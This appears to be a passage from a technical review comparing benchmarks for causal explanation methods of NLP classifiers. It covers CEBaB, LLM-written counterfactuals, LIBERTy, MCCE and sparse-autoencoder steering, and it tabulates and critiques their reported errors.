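Gradients may still be useful despite this ranking. The baseline and S-Learner use the direction of the aspect change and a separate network's predictions of the other aspect labels. TCAV uses neither, and returns the same vector for a given review and aspect whether the edit makes the food sound better or worse. A vector that matches the effect of one edit points roughly opposite to the effect of the other, so I'd expect an average cosine distance of about 1.00 even if the gradients contained useful information.

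The true effects are also somewhat noisy, so even a perfect method would have some error. For 176 combinations of review and goal, two workers wrote separate edits, and the resulting ratings mostly differed by no more than one star.

### Counterfactuals written by a language model

The baseline can only use reviews that already exist. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to write the edited version instead. This method needs only query access to the classifier, and it needs no labelled attributes if the prompt contains no example edits. It requires a causal graph because the prompt has to specify what should stay the same.

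One of Gat and colleagues' examples is a patient's message that mentions a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. In their causal graph, coughing can cause a sore throat. To measure the direct effect of the cough on a diagnosis, they ask GPT-4 to make the cough milder and leave the throat unchanged. To measure the total effect, they tell it that the throat may change too. GPT-4 followed the first prompt. With the second, it eased the sore throat in one version of the message and largely left it alone in another. Both versions are possible, but the average effect is correct only if the throat improves as often as it would in real patients. Gat and colleagues leave that problem to future research.

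They also developed a faster alternative based on matching. ChatGPT writes counterfactuals only during training, and an encoder learns to place each review close to its counterfactuals and far from reviews with the wrong aspects changed. To explain a prediction, the method picks the closest existing review that has the desired aspect value. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster than generating text.

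The table gives the average of the three errors for BERT, using either one counterfactual or the mean of ten.

| Source of the counterfactual | One | Ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a smaller model trained on human edits | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Matching with the trained encoder | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Matching on aspect labels (the earlier baseline) | 0.61 | 0.53 |
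| A random review with the desired aspect value | 0.69 | 0.59 |

ChatGPT's error was slightly more than half the baseline's. The trained encoder improved on the baseline much less, mainly because it was limited by the reviews it could choose from. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to those reviews, its error fell to 0.10.

They also ran a rare direct test of what labels contribute, training the encoder once with human aspect labels and once with labels predicted by ChatGPT. Averaged over five classifiers, L2 and cosine distance did not change, and the norm difference fell slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36. Human labels made little difference here, though whether a diner liked the food is easy to label.

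Gat and colleagues prove that counterfactual methods rank attributes in the correct order on average. A method that uses only the texts, the outputs and one attribute can get the order wrong, because a hidden common cause can produce the same data with the effects reversed. But the proof assumes that the errors in the counterfactuals average to zero. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model's edits meet this condition, and CEBaB can be used to test this only by comparing those edits with edits made by people.

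### Texts from a known causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid human edits by building a small artificial world for each dataset, with a causal graph and an equation for every attribute. The datasets contain statements by job applicants, interviews with nurses about violence at work, and descriptions of symptoms. Each graph has at least eight attributes. The job applications, for example, are produced like this:

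1. The equations and random noise determine an applicant's attributes, such as gender, education and work experience.
2. GPT-4o writes a personal statement from these attributes, a template based on a real statement, and a short description of the writer. The researchers turn off the randomness in its choice of words.
3. For the counterfactual, they keep the noise, template and writer, change one attribute, and recompute every attribute downstream. GPT-4o then writes the statement again.

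These are Pearl's three steps, and they give the true counterfactual within the artificial world. The effect includes any incidental change in GPT-4o's wording, although human annotators judged that the pairs differed in only one attribute.

Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five language models, from small fine-tuned ones to GPT-4o. They measured the average of the three errors and how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes would raise a class's probability more. Random guessing would be right about half the time on the second measure.

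| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the classifier's task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted attributes | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general-purpose sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE, which removes an attribute from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE's results cover only the symptom descriptions and models with accessible activations.

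The two main approaches rank in the opposite order from what Gat and colleagues found. Toker and colleagues suggest that people and language models both edit a text by changing as few words as possible, so language models do well when human edits are the standard. The language model that wrote the edits had the causal graph but not the equations, so its edits could reflect that gender influences education in this world, but not by how much.

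However, matching has an advantage in this test because the texts it chooses from were generated from the same equations and by the same model, GPT-4o, as the true counterfactuals. An auditor with real job applications would not have such texts. LIBERTy may therefore overstate how well matching works, just as CEBaB may overstate how well language-model edits work.

The best matching method also differed between the tests. In the tests on restaurant reviews, an encoder trained on the classifier's task did worse for BERT than choosing a review at random (0.73 against 0.69, where lower is better). In LIBERTy, such an encoder did best, particularly for DeBERTa, where its error was 0.16, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o. DeBERTa is itself an encoder trained on the same task, so the matching encoder was probably close to a copy of it.

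Even the best method can miss an important attribute. In GPT-4o's assessments of job applicants, work experience, education and race had the largest true effects. The best of the matching methods ranked education, work experience and age as the top three, while the method using language-model edits ranked education, work experience and socioeconomic status. An auditor using either method could have overlooked racial bias.

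### When some attributes have no labels

CEBaB has only four aspects, and most methods tested on it assume that all four have labels. Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, hid one or two of them from the methods. They tried to make up for the missing labels with information from a network's activations:

1. Take the activations H for all the reviews, and subtract everything that a linear model can predict from the visible labels. If C is the table of visible labels, the remainder is (I − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ)·H. Gao and Chen call its columns pseudo-concepts.
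2. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the visible labels and the pseudo-concepts.
3. To estimate an effect, change one label in this model, keep the pseudo-concepts fixed, and subtract the classifier's output for the original review.

For BERT, MCCE's average error was 0.75 whether one or two aspects were hidden, while S-Learner's rose from 0.81 to 0.90. The Causal Proxy Model did about as well as MCCE, with errors of 0.73 and 0.75, but it learns from expensive pairs of reviews and human-written counterfactuals, which MCCE doesn't need.

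Gao and Chen attribute the improvement to a reduction in the bias from hidden attributes, but the algebra suggests a different reason. In an ordinary least-squares model, adding inputs at right angles to the existing ones doesn't change the existing coefficients. In the earlier example of glasses and unlabelled grey hair, the pseudo-concept would be the part of grey hair that glasses can't predict, and the estimated effect of glasses would still be 0.6 instead of zero.

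The pseudo-concepts do help the linear model reproduce the classifier's output for each review. This matters for the subtraction in the third step, because any mismatch between the linear model and the classifier adds to the error. Gao and Chen use the same subtraction for S-Learner, whereas Abraham and colleagues subtracted one regression prediction from another, which cancelled out much of the mismatch. This difference may partly explain why S-Learner's L2 error for BERT was 1.10 with one aspect hidden, compared with 0.74 in the original test. MCCE may still be useful for predicting individual changes, but these results don't show that it corrects for a missing attribute.

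### Features with and without labels in language models

Researchers who study the inside of language models face a similar choice. They can learn a direction for a concept from labelled examples, or train a sparse autoencoder without labels and search its thousands of features for one that matches the concept. One way to test a feature is to change it inside the model, which is called steering, and check whether the concept appears in the generated text.

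*AxBench* (2025) compares steering methods, and its main conclusion is that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. A language model wrote some of its text, including ordinary answers to instructions and answers it was told to relate to a chosen concept, even if the result wasn't fully coherent. The concept-related answers probably express the concept more bluntly than ordinary writing does, which could favour methods that learn from them over features learned from ordinary text.

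Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute the conclusion in *Steering LLMs?*, which they describe as a partial rebuttal. In their experiments on the same benchmark, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, the fine-tuning method used as the reference. They also report that, contrary to earlier findings, high sparsity may not be crucial for steering.

However, they used supervision to select and label the features when they got the result close to LoRA's. The autoencoder may well contain a good direction for a concept, but finding it required labels, as it did for Locatello and colleagues with image factors.

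Steering is also an incomplete test of an explanation, because a feature can make a model write about a concept even if the model didn't rely on that feature for the output being explained.

### The tests side by side

The error in the next table is the average of L2, cosine distance and norm difference. The first three groups are for BERT, and the LIBERTy results are averages over its models and datasets.

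| Test | Method | Access | Labels | Graph | Error | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Approximate counterfactuals | outputs | yes | no | 0.62 | |
| | S-Learner | outputs | yes | no | 0.64 | |
| | INLP | activations | yes | no | 0.71 | |
| | TCAV | activations, gradients | yes | no | 0.87 | |
| Gat and colleagues | ChatGPT edits, no examples | outputs | no | yes | 0.36 | one generated text per edit |
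| | Matching with the trained encoder | outputs | human or predicted | yes | 0.55 | up to 1,000 times faster than generation |
| Gao and Chen | MCCE | outputs, activations | two of four aspects | no | 0.75 | |
| Toker and colleagues | Matching, task-trained encoder | outputs | changed attribute | no | 0.34 | |
| | Language-model edits | outputs | no | yes | 0.55 | |
| *AxBench* | Sparse autoencoders | activations | no, for training | no | behind simple baselines | |
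| Jørgensen and Hansen | Sparse autoencoders, supervised selection | activations | yes | no | close to LoRA | |

Errors from different tests are not directly comparable, even on the same dataset. The baseline's average error for BERT was 0.62 in the original test and 0.61 in Gat and colleagues' version, but 1.05 in Gao and Chen's.

The most important missing comparison would change only one requirement and keep the classifier, the edits and the explanation method the same. In CEBaB, TCAV and the baseline differ in their access to the network, whether they know the direction of the edit, and what their results measure, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap between them comes from access. A better test would run one method with exact gradients, with gradients estimated from queries, and with top labels only.

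Some studies have varied the labels or causal assumptions that a method uses. Gat and colleagues replaced human labels with predicted ones, and Gao and Chen varied the number of visible attributes. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts with different causal assumptions, and the best one held the confounders fixed and let the downstream attributes change. LIBERTy would allow a more precise test because its equations are known. Researchers could reverse one arrow in the graph they give a method and measure how much the error grows.

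None of these tests includes the latent-factor method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, or a similar one. An unnamed factor doesn't correspond to any particular edit, so a person would first have to match factors to attributes, and the result would depend partly on how they did it. The tests in the table use only text. For images, known effects still come mostly from drawings and pasted objects, such as Goyal and colleagues' coloured bars. The newest classifiers in CEBaB's follow-ups and LIBERTy date from 2024, so the rankings may not hold for current models.
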